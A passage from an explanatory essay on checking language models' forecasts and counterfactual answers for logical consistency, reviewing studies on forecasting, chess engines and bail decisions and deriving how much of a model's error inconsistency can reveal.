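The test can't catch every bad answer, either. In another of Rovai's cases, the treatment works partly through an intermediate variable, like blood pressure. The question was how much the treatment would change the outcome if the intermediate variable stayed as it would have been without treatment. The data allow anything from −0.38 to +0.19, so they don't show whether this direct effect is harmful or helpful. The language model answered −0.09 every time, which is within that range, so no consistency test based on these data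 could show that it was wrong.

Rovai's main test relies on the rules of probability and on the link between counterfactuals and facts, which follows from the composition axiom. It does not test the effectiveness or reversibility axioms.

### What a direct test of the axioms would need

None of these studies checks a language model's answers about real events against composition between two variables, effectiveness and reversibility. Panayiotou and colleagues built a program that satisfied all three without exception, but it calculates its answers from equations it already has. They then tested two learned causal models on counterfactual questions but measured only the errors, so it is still unknown whether either one obeys the axioms. On one family of yes/no models, the mean squared errors were 0.20 and 0.52.

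A direct test could reuse the previous section's questions about the drug, with real records in place of the invented patient. I would mainly add Monteiro and colleagues' idea of scoring deliberately bad methods. For a language model, one such method answers that nothing else would have been different. Another ignores the patient's chart and answers about patients in general. We can use the drug model to work out how each method would answer the seven questions.

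| Rule | "Nothing would have been different" | Patients in general |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: A ≤ C ≤ 1 − B | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1, passes | 0.45 ≤ 0.90 ≤ 0.95, passes |
| Composition, with the facts: D = 1 | 1, passes | 0.79, fails |
| Effectiveness: E = 0 | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| Reversibility: F + G ≤ 1 | 0 + 0, passes | 1 + 0.125, fails |

Ignoring the chart breaks two of the four rules, but denying every effect breaks none, as explained earlier. The test should therefore include some cases where the effect is well established, such as a patient with severe type 1 diabetes who went without insulin for a month.

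Questions about real events also have a problem that arithmetic puzzles don't: a language model may have read many discussions of a famous event, such as whether a war would have started without a particular assassination, and may repeat a common answer to each question separately. If those answers violate an axiom, the inconsistency is real, but it reflects what the model has read more than how it reasons through a new case. Tests can avoid this problem by using recent or private records.

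The tester also has no equations for a real event, so they can't confirm that the right answers would pass. The best substitute is to ask experts the same questions in the same words. If doctors also break the reversibility rule on a set of questions, and explain that they took the supposition to mean a milder illness, the tester should rewrite the questions before counting anything against the AI. It would also help to ask the same questions about simulated patients whose equations the tester has. An AI that breaks the rules much more often on real records than on simulated ones may be struggling with the wording or the missing detail, and the tester can read those cases first.

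## What tests of forecasters and superhuman models have found

Consistency tests are mainly tried out on forecasts because the outcomes eventually become known. A tester can score models' forecasts for consistency now, wait for the events, and see whether the more consistent models were also more accurate. The same check is impossible for a counterfactual question, such as whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, because nobody ever learns the answer.

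### Which forecasting rules apply to counterfactuals

Seven of the ten rules for forecasts that Paleka and colleagues tested also hold under any single supposition. For example, if we suppose that the pharmacy had run out of the drug, the probabilities that the patient would have been well on 12 June and that they would not have been must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.

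The other three use conditional probabilities, and a tester can't turn them into counterfactual rules by replacing "given that" with "had". One of them requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. In the drug model, 150 of the 400 patients go without the drug and 90% of those recover. The product is 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.3375, which matches the 135 of 400 patients who both go without the drug and recover. But if nobody received the drug, only 45% would recover. Replacing the 90% with 45% gives about 0.17, half of what the rule requires, so an AI that answered every question correctly would fail the test.

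The rule works again if every part of it uses the same supposition. Without the drug, blood pressure would fall in half of all patients, and 90% of that half would recover, so both would happen for 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of patients. The 90% applies to patients whose blood pressure would have fallen without the drug, not to those whose blood pressure did fall.

### How good AI forecasters are now

On ordinary questions about future events, AI forecasters now do about as well as the best humans. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for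 systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity for this reason. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

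The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within chance variation (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the two groups was about 20 points.

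AI forecasters may be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested AI models about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no recent measurements.

### Chess engines that misjudge equivalent positions

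Chess engines were superhuman long before AI forecasters were competitive. People can see that an engine wins its games, but they can't judge most of its evaluations of single positions. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero in 2023 with four rules that any amateur can verify:

- *Board transformations*: rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and no castling.
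- *Position mirroring*: swapping the two players' positions changes nothing for the player to move.
- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, making it changes nothing.
- *Recommended moves*: making the move the engine considers best changes nothing.

The last two rules resemble composition. An evaluation is based on best play from both sides, so it should not change when a player makes the best move.

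Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
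| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Serious failures were rare, but some were bad enough to lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

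A genetic algorithm that searched for failures found serious ones much more often than random sampling did. With random positions and a stronger setting of the engine, 0.05% of the board transformations changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. In three runs of the genetic algorithm, 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% did, which is four to ten times as many. However, the genetic algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05, about 9% compared with 15% for random positions.

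When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving an evaluation, the number of failures fell by a smaller factor, between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found failures of all four rules in Stockfish, an engine with a different design.

### Early language models on forecasts and bail

The same paper tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, many of them about the 2030s. The results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows the share of sets with a strong violation, as the paper defines it.

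| Rule | Sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and sports records never get worse | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of A given B times the probability of B equals the probability of B given A times the probability of A. GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the other three rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated rules may therefore keep exposing errors as models improve.

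The 58.8% is less striking than it looks next to the 10.9%, because the paper scores the two rules differently. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation is a gap of more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the paper takes the square root of the gap before comparing it with 0.2, so any gap above 0.04 counts. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4, and A given B 0.6. The probability of B given A must then be 0.48, and an answer of 0.39 is already a strong violation. The percentages are still a fair way to compare the two models on the same rule, though not to compare the rules with each other.

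Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the test of different wordings. Fluri and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% in the test of opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% in the test of different wordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% in the test of Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule test had only 51 sets of questions, so its increase amounts to five more failures and could be chance. There was no sign that making the model more consistent on one rule made it more consistent on the others.

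To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing only the criminal record to make it better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Few people would defend those decisions, though they violate a principle of justice rather than a law of logic. A model that denied bail to everyone would pass this test. The researchers think the failure rate was low because each case consisted of only a few facts, which lets a model apply a simple rule.

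In another legal test, a smaller model judged whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" decisions.

### Ten rules compared with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues were the first of these researchers to compare consistency with accuracy on a large set of forecasts. They built forecasters from eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten consistency rules. The researchers measured accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions made from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024.

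The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage score on each rule and its Brier score. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could satisfy the rule by answering 50% to everything.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News | Satisfied by always answering 50%? |
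|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of P get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
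| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P is the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The paper's best-known result, a correlation of 0.92, is for a rule about conditional probability. For the seven rules that apply unchanged to counterfactuals, the correlations range from −0.36 to 0.68. Someone testing counterfactual answers therefore can't cite the 0.92 as support for rules such as the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

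Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes three of the checks, and the last column shows it passes seven. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations. This may be because a model that can't predict the outcome can answer close to 50%, which keeps it consistent on the other checks but makes it inaccurate. The pattern is weaker on questions from forecasting sites, and with so few forecasters it could be chance. Still, it gives testers a reason to include checks that a constant 50% answer fails. One such check applies directly to counterfactuals: the probability that, without the drug, the patient would have been well or had normal pressure should equal the probability that they would have been well plus the probability that they would have had normal pressure without being well.

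The correlation also depends on the choice of score. For the weighted-average rule on questions from forecasting sites, it is 0.20 with the arbitrage score but 0.77 with the frequentist score for the same answers. Over all ten rules, the frequentist score gives 0.85 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 for news questions. Because the correlations depend so much on the scoring formula, they are rough guides.

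The paper also compared Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to see how much general ability explains. The correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions. Consistency over all ten rules correlated more strongly with accuracy than MMLU error rates did, on both question sets and with both scores. But this doesn't show that consistency helps predict accuracy beyond what general ability already predicts. Testing that would require comparing forecasters of equal ability or removing the effect of ability statistically.

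Even o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was often inconsistent. On questions from forecasting sites, its arbitrage score exceeded the threshold for 58% of the pairs of opposites and 41% of the sets testing the conditional rule that had the 0.92 correlation.

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that will resolve by 2028. Testers can score a model's consistency on these sets now and compare it with the model's accuracy in 2028.

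### Fifteen models and one day's stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ran the most thorough test of recent models. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns without naming the company, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges. Each of the 100 cases had 14 questions, asked in separate sessions. The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

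The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 answers would have to change by 0.199 for all of them to fit a single probability distribution. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked in largely the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

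Andrews and Sarkar conclude that the models differ more in coherence than in accuracy. The raw ranges exaggerate the contrast, because a perfectly consistent model has a profit of zero but no model can get a Brier score near zero on stock returns. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew that distribution exactly would still score about 0.205 on these 14 questions. Most of each model's Brier score therefore comes from chance that no forecaster could remove, and the models may differ a great deal in the small part that remains. The comparison of model pairs is more informative. The study could separate 101 of the 105 pairs by coherence but only 32 by accuracy. With just 100 cases, a tester can therefore usually tell which of two models is more coherent, but usually can't tell from the outcomes which is more accurate.

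Some of the models finished training after the test period, so they may also have learned from data that covers it. This could improve their accuracy scores even if they have no skill at forecasting.

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers chose partly because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. In these experiments, the result changed easily with the questions and the wording.

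Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about two stocks, then added questions about both together. The profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test. Adding questions can only raise the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Sets with closer logical links still had higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Counterfactual questions about one patient are closely linked too, since the drug, the pressure and the recovery appear in several of them.

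**Irrelevant details.** The researchers added a short personal note to the questions, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one saying that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Moving every answer towards 70% would explain the second effect, because the model would raise the probability of an unlikely event by more than it lowered that of its opposite, and the two would add up to more than 1. A patient's chart contains many details of this kind, so a tester should try the questions with and without them.

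The model became more coherent when it was told how often past returns had fallen in each range. It became much less coherent when it was told to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment, or when it was given a real news headline about the company. Information that could improve a forecast can therefore make a set of forecasts less consistent, perhaps because the model weighs it differently in each session.

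Incoherence almost vanished when the model received all 14 questions at once. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, but asking about two loosely related events together increased it. The improvement seems to have come from making the logical relation between questions visible, not simply from presenting more questions at once.

For a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the profit in the basic test. No outcomes exist yet for these dates, so the test resembles one on counterfactuals in this respect. The longer instructions may explain some of the increase.

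### Good forecasters are still inconsistent

A system can be far more accurate than the models of 2024 and still break simple rules of probability. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that searches the news before it answers. They used 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and generated related questions for each. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.152. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the mean squared error was 0.047, a typical gap of about 0.22, which is roughly what we would see if the forecaster gave both a probability of 61%. For lists of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the typical gap was about 0.47.

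Much of this was random variation. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of the forecaster, violations of these two rules fell by 42%. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, gave nearly the same answers every time. The difference may come from the news search, which can return different articles in each run.

### What the correlations can support

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, and so did Andrews and Sarkar. Part of this correlation follows from logic, because answers that no probability distribution could produce can't all be the true probabilities. The rest may come from general ability, since a stronger model may be better at both forecasting and logic even if neither skill contributes to the other.

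To test whether consistency improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to fit selected consistency rules, but accuracy did not reliably improve. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead trained a small model for accuracy on about 50,000 questions from news articles, rewarding correct answers and suitable confidence. Andrews reports that training on forecast outcomes reduced arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training did not target consistency directly. Training for accuracy therefore seems to improve consistency somewhat, but there is much weaker evidence that making forecasts more consistent improves their accuracy.

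The samples of models are also small. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.97. This assumes that the models are independent, but five of them are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than random guessing, to avoid inflating their correlations, but they warn that their selection was limited and may not represent future models. A correlation over a wide range of ability can also disappear among the best models, which people most want to compare. Fluri and colleagues found that differences in consistency between chess engines of different designs didn't necessarily match differences in their playing strength.

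These correlations compare averages over hundreds of answers. They may help a hospital choose between two AI systems, but a doctor can't use them to decide whether to believe the chosen system's answer about one patient. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, gave answers that allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 in six of the 100 cases.

### Simulated worlds, where someone can check

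These comparisons with accuracy all concern events that did or did not happen, so they don't show whether consistency also goes with accuracy on counterfactual questions. Simulations could test this. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) run a simulated world up to some point, describe it to a model, and ask what will happen next. They then replay the world about 1,000 times with different random events to get the probabilities that a perfect forecaster would state. This lets them subtract from each score the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, which nobody can do exactly for stock returns.

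One of their simulations is an epidemic among 5,000 people. The models are given the first 20 days and predict how many more people will be infected by day 40 or day 60, with or without a vaccination campaign on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Models that scored higher on an index of general ability also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.67).

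The models did worse when they had to use an observed fact. In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked for a forecast, revealed something that would happen later in the game, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they changed them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. None of the 24 models beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used how often the event happened in other games. Lee and colleagues asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

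This weakness matters for counterfactuals, because the doctor's question also requires the AI to learn from the fact that the patient took the drug and recovered. The vaccine questions don't require this, because they ask about an intervention on a future that no one has seen. To make them counterfactual, a tester could show the model the full record of one epidemic without the vaccine and ask how many people would have been infected in that same epidemic with it. Rerunning the simulation with the vaccine added and the same random seed would give the answer, if the program assigns the same chance events to the same people in both runs. The tester could then add questions based on composition and reversibility, count the violations, and check whether the models that break the axioms most often also give the least accurate answers.

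## How much of a model's error inconsistency can reveal

A correlation between inconsistency and accuracy describes models on average. For a single set of answers, geometry gives a guaranteed minimum for the total error, which a tester can calculate without knowing any of the right answers. This minimum is often far below the actual error, and some errors don't raise it above zero.

### Splitting the error in two

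Suppose we again plot an AI's probabilities as a point, q, with one coordinate for each answer. The solid that the coherent points form is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, because a mixture of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. The right answers form a point t, which is in the set because true probabilities are coherent. If c is the coherent point nearest to q, then

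```
|q − t|²  ≥  |q − c|²  +  |c − t|²
```

The left side is the AI's total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between its answers and the right ones. The first term on the right is the squared distance from the AI's answers to the nearest coherent point, which the tester can calculate. The second is the squared error that would remain after moving the answers to that point, and nobody can calculate it without knowing t.

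If the AI's answers are coherent, c is the same point as q and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Otherwise, the proof uses the angle at c in the triangle with corners q, c and t. The line from c to t lies inside the coherent set. If the angle were less than 90°, a short step from c along that line would reach a coherent point closer to q, which contradicts c being the nearest one. The angle is therefore at least 90°, so the square of the longest side, from q to t, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two.

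Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove a more general inequality in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), the preprint of their 2009 paper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they hold. The inequality replaces squared distance with the distance measure that corresponds to any chosen proper scoring rule. The paper uses it to extend the accuracy argument given earlier from the Brier score to all proper scoring rules. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the argument further, to scores that are not simply a sum over the separate answers.

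Dragonevskiy points out that the inequality also holds for the larger convex set that remains when a tester checks only some of the rules of probability. A partial check therefore gives a valid minimum, though possibly a lower one than a full check would give.

### An AI that reveals 6% of its error

Suppose exactly one of two events must happen, with true probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an AI gives 0.6 to both. The nearest coherent answers are 0.5 and 0.5.

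| | First event | Second event | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers to the truth | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| AI's answers to the nearest coherent point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Nearest coherent point to the truth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The inconsistency reveals 0.02 of a total squared error of 0.34, about 6%. The test uses only the sum of the two answers, where the errors mostly cancel because the AI gave the likely event too low a probability and the unlikely one too high a probability. If both probabilities had instead been 0.1 too high, the errors would not cancel and the inconsistency would reveal the whole error.

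A tester who doesn't know the truth can calculate the 0.02 but not the 6%. The AI's total error would be 0.02 if the true probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.52 if the first event were certain. The tester can conclude only that the total lies between these two values.

### Which errors each test catches

The simplest consistency tests miss some large errors. For example, an AI that swaps "yes" and "no" gives a probability of 0.1 to an event whose true probability is 0.9, and 0.9 to its opposite. It passes the test that the two answers add up to 1, even though its squared error, summed over both answers, is 1.28.

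The same swap is easy to catch with three outcomes. The table shows an example in which exactly one of the three must happen and their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each row applies a different systematic error to these probabilities.

| What the AI does | Second outcome and its opposite must add up to 1 | First outcome must not be likelier than "first or second" | Three outcomes must add up to 1 |
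|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, passes | 0.5 > 0.2, fails | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2, fails |
| Answers 50% to everything | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes | 1.5, fails |
| Adds 0.1 to every answer | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, fails | 0.6 ≤ 0.9, passes | 1.3, fails |
| Is overconfident, and squares the odds | 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.94, passes | About 0.71, fails |
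| Permutes the three values to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, passes | 0.2 ≤ 0.7, passes | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1, passes |

Failing a test still doesn't reveal the whole error. The swapped answers to the three outcomes have a squared error of 0.52. The nearest coherent point subtracts 1/3 from each answer, so the inconsistency reveals 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33 of the 0.52, or 64%. Answering 50% to all three outcomes gives errors half as large as the swap's, so the inconsistency again reveals 64%.

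No logical test can catch the permutation if the AI applies it in every answer, because the answers would be right if the three outcomes had traded places, and the rules of probability would be the same in that case. The swap passes with two outcomes for the same reason. Each outcome is the opposite of the other, so swapping "yes" and "no" is a permutation. With three outcomes, the opposite of one is the other two together, so the swap gives a single outcome the probability of a pair, which breaks the rules.

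### What more questions can add

Adding a question never lowers the distance to coherence, but it can lower the share of the error that the inconsistency reveals, since each new answer brings its own error. A question helps reveal error when it is linked to the others, because their answers restrict what its answer can be; an unrelated question only adds to the total error.

We can calculate how much of an AI's error its inconsistency reveals if the errors are independent, equally large on average, and as likely to be too high as too low. When the AI gives probabilities for three outcomes, only two of the answers are free, because they determine the third. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent point keeps the part of the error that changes in the free answers could have produced and removes the rest. On average, inconsistency therefore reveals at least a share of the error equal to the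 number of answers that are not free divided by the number of questions.

| Questions | Number | Free answers | Average share revealed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Three outcomes | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Three outcomes and the three pairs of them | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Every combination of four outcomes | 14 | 3 | 79% |

The last row has the same structure as the 14 questions about each stock that Andrews and Sarkar used.

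Rules that only set a limit reveal less of the error. If one answer must not exceed another and their true values are equal, independent errors break the rule half the time, and the inconsistency reveals a quarter of the squared error on average. If the true values are far apart, small errors almost never break the rule.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) tested this geometry by giving each question in a set to one of four language models at random. Kotawala predicted the average squared distance to coherence from how much the models disagreed. The prediction was within 7% of the measured value for opposites, lists of exclusive outcomes and "P or Q". For "P and Q", the measured value was 17% below the prediction, because the models' average answers were usually well within the limits.

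Slips are only part of a model's error. Suppose they account for half of the squared error, and the other half comes from a misjudgement that moves all the answers to a different coherent point. Asking about an event and its opposite would then reveal 25% of the squared error on average, and asking the 14 questions would reveal 39%. No number of questions would reveal more than 50%.

According to Andrews, a complete set of checks covers everything that rationality implies for the answers given. New questions might reveal more, but only until they cover every event that bears on the case. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster is coherent whatever anyone asks, so consistency checks reveal none of the error.

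### How much it reveals in practice

Kotawala also measured how far the Brier score falls when a program moves answers to the nearest coherent point. The four models tested were small or older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. On sets of two or three related forecasts, the average score fell from 0.220 to 0.208, or 5.5%. On larger sets of up to eight questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it fell from 0.220 to 0.174, or 21%. By the inequality, the score falls by at least the part that the inconsistency reveals, so the inconsistency revealed at most 5.5% of the average score on the small sets and 21% on the larger ones.

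Those shares are of the whole Brier score, which includes error that chance makes unavoidable. A second measurement isolates the calibration error, an avoidable part of the score. This error is zero if events happen as often as predicted at every probability, so that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent point reduced the calibration error by 36%, from 0.036 to 0.023. A correction based on the outcomes of other questions reduced it to 0.0004. Most of the calibration error was therefore compatible with coherent answers, and finding it required outcomes, which a tester of counterfactual answers doesn't have.

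The inequality fails if the questions aren't related in the way the tester assumed, because the right answers may then lie outside the range the tester counts as coherent. On question sets about "P or Q", moving the answers into that range made the Brier score slightly worse, by 0.0027. That could be chance (p = 0.07), but Kotawala attributes it to a few sets whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed rule. An ambiguous supposition could cause the same failure in a counterfactual test.

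Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the error left in consistent answers from seven current models. One problem gives reports from several sources about whether a factory will close, along with each source's track record. In separate sessions, Potash asked the models how likely the closure was, how likely it was that one source was careful, how likely the closure would be if that source were careful, and how likely it would be if that source were careless. The last three answers imply a probability of closure, which should match the direct answer. Potash could also calculate the right answers.

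The table shows the average error of the direct answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, an error of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Each model answered 130 sets. A set is "consistent" if the direct and implied answers differed by at most 0.1, and "inconsistent" if they differed by more than 0.5. The table leaves out the sets in between.

| Model | Consistent sets | Error | Inconsistent sets | Error |
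|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 91 | 0.29 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 73 | 0.24 | 20 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63 | 0.41 | 25 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 59 | 0.21 | 26 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53 | 0.34 | 32 | 0.89 |

Inconsistent answers had two to five times the error of consistent ones, so a large gap is a good reason to distrust an answer. A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol's error totaled about 44 over all 130 sets, and roughly half of it came from the 94 sets with almost no inconsistency.

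Much of this remaining error probably came from assumptions that a model applied to every question. The average error over all seven models was about 0.1 for every kind of answer when problems stated all the probabilities as numbers, but between 0.63 and 0.72 when they used only words such as "usually". If a model takes "usually" to mean 70% in every session when the hidden figure is 90%, its answers will agree with each other but all be wrong.

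### Composition tests on the drug case

Whether a composition test can catch an error about the patient who took the drug and recovered also depends on whether the error comes from a slip or a shared assumption. The rule A ≤ C from the earlier set of questions is a weak test here. The right answers are 0.25 for A and 1 for C, so an AI that answers A correctly could answer 0.3 to C, an error of 0.7, and still pass.

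Composition gives a stricter test if the tester separates the patients whose blood pressure would have been normal without the drug from those whose pressure would have stayed high. A patient in the first group would have done as well as if something else had made their pressure normal, and a patient in the second as well as if something had kept it high. The chance of recovery without the drug should therefore equal

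```
P(normal) × P(well if made normal)  +  P(high) × P(well if kept high)
```

This also requires that severe and mild cases be equally likely to recover at a given blood pressure, which is true in the drug model.

Suppose the AI doesn't account for the fact that a patient who received the drug was more likely to have been severely ill. It then estimates a 50% chance that the illness was mild, when the correct figure is 25%. The table compares making this error in one session with making it in all of them.

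| If the pharmacy had run out of the drug | Right answer | Forgets once | Forgets every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the pressure have been normal? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Would the patient have been well if something had made it normal? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Would the patient have been well if something had kept it high? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Would the patient have been well? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being well, from the formula | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
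| Gap between the last two rows | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The AI that forgets every time makes more mistakes but passes the consistency test. A doctor who asked it only the fourth question would get twice the correct probability, and comparing that answer with its other answers would not reveal the error.

Because the formula multiplies answers, the answers that satisfy it don't form a convex set, so the inequality from the start of this section doesn't apply to all four, but a simpler bound does. The direct answer and the one from the formula are two estimates of the same probability, so if they differ by 0.25, their squared errors must add up to at least 0.25²/2, or about 0.031. For the AI that forgets once, the squared errors add up to 0.0625, so the gap reveals half of the total. If the two estimates have equally large errors that average zero and have correlation r, the gap reveals an average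 share of (1 − r)/2. This share is half when the errors are independent, 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when the errors are identical.

Potash's results include two slips of this kind. One problem gave records of 300 batteries from two production lines, some charged slowly and some fast. The older line's batteries lasted better when charged slowly, and technicians had charged most of them that way. Potash asked what share would have lasted if every battery had been charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the share that lasted among the batteries actually charged slowly. But its answers about the separate production lines were all correct and implied 60.5%, which exposed the mistake. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. If the records had omitted another cause of battery failure, such as heat, a model's overall answer could have matched the one implied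 by its answers about the separate lines, and both could have been wrong.

A tester can catch a shared assumption only with a fact that conflicts with it. Suppose hospital records show that 75% of the patients with this history had been severely ill, and doctors know that pressure stays high in severe cases without the drug. The first answer in the table must then be 0.25. Both AIs fail on that question, and the one that forgot every time would now have to change a correct answer to keep its 0.5 for recovery.

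## Answers that are consistent and systematically wrong

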